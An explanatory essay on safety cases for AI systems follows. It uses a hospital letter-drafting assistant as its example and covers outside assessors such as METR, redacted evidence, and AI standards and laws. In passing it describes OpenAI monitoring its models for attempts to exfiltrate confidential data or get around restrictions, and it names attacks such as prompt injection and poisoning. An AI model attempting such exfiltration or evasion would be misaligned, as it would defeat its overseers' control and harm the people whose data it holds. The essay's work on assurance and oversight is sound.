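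A case starts from a claim precise enough to be false. Its authors then explain why the evidence supports the claim, and record what could still make it wrong. A very small one for the hospital assistant might look like this:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Patient information leaves the hospital only in a signed letter to the registered family doctor, and fewer than one letter in 1,000 contains something that doctor should not have | Fewer than one letter in 10,000 leaves the hospital with a wrong dose |
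| Argument | The model has no other route out, and it rarely overshares by the one it has | The model rarely gets a dose wrong, and a separate program catches nearly all the wrong doses |
| Evidence | The hospital runs the model on its own computers. Engineers have reviewed the code that chooses the address. Testers failed to redirect a letter. Clinicians found no leak in 3,000 letters | 300 letters contained no wrong dose. The checker caught all 300 planted errors |
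| Strongest doubt | Clinicians may not recognise a leak when they read one | The medicines list in the record may itself be wrong |

Engineers can establish the first half of the confidentiality claim, which concerns the routes data can take, by reading code and, for some systems, by proof, as with information-flow control. The second half is a matter of judgement. In the *PrivacyAlign* study, pairs of people who read the same message disagreed more than a fifth of the time about whether it contained a leak. If the hospital's reviewers notice only half of all leaks, 3,000 clean letters support an upper limit of one leaking letter in 500, not one in 1,000. The hospital could measure how many leaks reviewers notice by planting known ones in the sample. It could also narrow the claim to categories that reviewers do recognise, such as remarks about family members.

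The doubt about integrity is more serious, because better testing of the model and the checker can't remove it. Both programs read the same medicines list, so if a clerk mistyped a dose or somebody altered it, the model copies the error and the checker finds a match. If one record in 1,000 contained a wrong dose, at least that share of letters would too, which is ten times the claimed limit. The evidence supports the narrower claim that letters reproduce the recorded doses. To claim that the doses are right, the hospital needs evidence that the record is accurate, perhaps from pharmacists who compare the list with the medicines that a sample of patients brought in.

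Neither claim is about reasoning traces, and no part of this case depends on a trace being faithful, though a doctor may find one useful when she checks a diagnosis. A claim about diagnoses would be much harder to support, because the hospital has no program that can look up the right answer.

### The danger of arguing for what one already believes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. A team trying to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and read ambiguous results favourably. She would rather engineers try to show that it is unsafe.

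The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the case had become paperwork to confirm what everyone already believed.

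Haddon-Cave wanted to keep such cases but make them shorter, bring them closer to the people who operate the equipment, and rename them "risk cases" so that authors would look for risks. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in the assurance of critical software who also defend the method, ask authors to record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and to answer each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. Without a written case, a hospital that launches an assistant still relies on somebody's belief that it is safe, but nobody else can examine that belief.

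The reply works only if the doubts have consequences. A project team can fill in a row labelled "strongest doubt" with something harmless. The hospital should assign that row to someone who didn't build the assistant, has time to challenge the argument and can delay the launch. If the team's own clinicians chose the 300 letters they tested, that person should be free to choose another 300 to test.

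### Safety cases at AI companies

AI companies have only recently begun to use safety cases. In October 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* listed three obstacles: the methodology was at an early stage, nobody knew how to assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous abilities, and developers and regulators still had to build the capacity to review cases.

Two years later, the first two problems remain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating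 practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

By November OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this process from training to release, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarizes the main steps in Japanese. A model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff and then to customers, and a safety review assesses the model and its safeguards before each move. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the release. An internal advisory group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

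During research, OpenAI depends mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it holds that training a model to behave well can't yet be relied on alone to prevent harm. This is close to the IET's third step, in which a conventional barrier performs the functions that can't be entrusted to the AI. Once staff use a model for real tasks, it can reach internal messages and source code, so isolation offers less protection. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI then monitors everything its frontier models generate, watching especially for attempts to extract data or send confidential information to unauthorised destinations.

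A hospital can't simply adopt such a case as its own. OpenAI's review might give the hospital some confidence that the model won't try to get around its restrictions, but it doesn't cover the hospital's medicines lists, its register of family doctors or the nurse's private remarks. OpenAI also has an interest in a favourable result because it is reviewing its own model.

### Outside assessors and blacked-out evidence

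Outside assessors address that conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators who have expertise, own no shares in the company, and don't depend on it financially or operationally. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and described procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

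METR's work at Anthropic shows that an assessor can see much more than may reach the public. METR was studying how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not patient data, but the problem for readers is the same. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the task for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

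METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

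A company's public wording can be accurate and still leave out what matters. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. Readers of the public statement could not have known how close the company was to doubling its speed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's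 early warning threshold.

When the evidence behind an assessment is redacted, readers can't check the argument, so they have to estimate how often the assessor is wrong. They can't work that out from the verdict alone. Suppose a hospital manager thinks there is a 70% chance that a supplier's system is sound, and that an assessor approves 95% of sound systems. If the assessor also approves 5% of unsound ones, an approval raises the manager's confidence to 98%. If the assessor approves 60% of unsound ones, the same approval raises it only to 79%.

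In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but wants them to be able to form their own view on the difficult judgements. Published evidence lets outside scientists tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one, and lets rival companies copy methods that work. She accepts limits on what evaluators publish. For example, when METR investigated a security incident at OpenAI, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

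Cotra also doubts that checking safety cases is the best use of assessors at present. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, so investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. That objection is weaker for a hospital assistant, because a claim such as "fewer than one letter in 10,000 has a wrong dose" is specific enough to check, and the hospital already has the records to do so.

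The hospital would also have to redact its evidence, which consists largely of patients' letters. It could let an outside assessor read the originals on its premises, then publish the claims, the sampling method, the number of letters, every type of failure and a description of whatever it withheld. A second assessor could draw a new sample. Redaction would weaken this case less than it weakened METR's report, because the withheld letters are examples of what was counted, and readers don't need them to interpret the count.

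### What standards and laws require

The rules on AI security mostly tell organisations what to consider, document and test. They rarely state how low the risk has to be.

NIST's AI 100-2e2025, published in March 2025, catalogues attacks on AI systems, including data poisoning, prompt injection and the theft of training data, and describes known defences and their limits. It is voluntary guidance and doesn't certify anything, but the hospital could use it as a list of doubts that it should address in its assurance case.

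The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. Its 13 principles use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Under the code, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes and then uses it has duties as developer, operator and custodian of the data.

To keep data confidential, the hospital must protect training and test data from unauthorised access and give the assistant only the permissions it needs. It should include membership inference in its threat analysis. Developers should check that users can't reconstruct training data from a model's outputs. To protect integrity, developers must document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they use it, because they will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. They should also record when they obtained the data, and they must publish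 hashes of model components that they share. The hospital must rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use, and should hire independent security testers.

The code is weaker on opaque reasoning, because it only recommends making outputs explainable. But if an organisation counts human oversight as a protection, it must build and verify technical measures that support that oversight. A hospital couldn't rely on a doctor's signature alone, for example. It would need something like the source passages shown beside each dose, with evidence that they help. The UK government also warns operators that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls they apply.

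The government wrote the code as the basis for an international standard from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI published a first version, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and by early 2026 followed it with a full European standard, EN 304 223, which keeps the code's 13 principles. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, so a hospital could write it into its agreement with a supplier.

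The EU's AI Act is binding, and two of its articles bear directly on these risks, but they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state how accurate, robust and secure the system proved in testing, what could reduce that performance, and what human oversight it needs. This information goes to the hospital and is separate from a patient's right to an explanation. The article doesn't require the system to show a reasoning trace, or require any trace it does show to be faithful.

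Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs are fed back into it, as could happen if the hospital trained its assistant on uncorrected letters.

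These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and a year later for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The technical standards meant to explain how to comply weren't ready in time. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on amendments that moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

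Which date applies to the hospital assistant, if either, depends on what it does. A tool that only drafts letters for a doctor to check may not be high-risk. One that recommends doses may count as a medical device, which could bring in the later date. One that decides who is eligible for public healthcare services, such as a place in a rehabilitation clinic, would probably fall under the earlier date. Even then, Article 15 doesn't set a failure rate. The hospital or its supplier would have to choose one, declare how accurate the system is, and be ready to defend the figure to a regulator.
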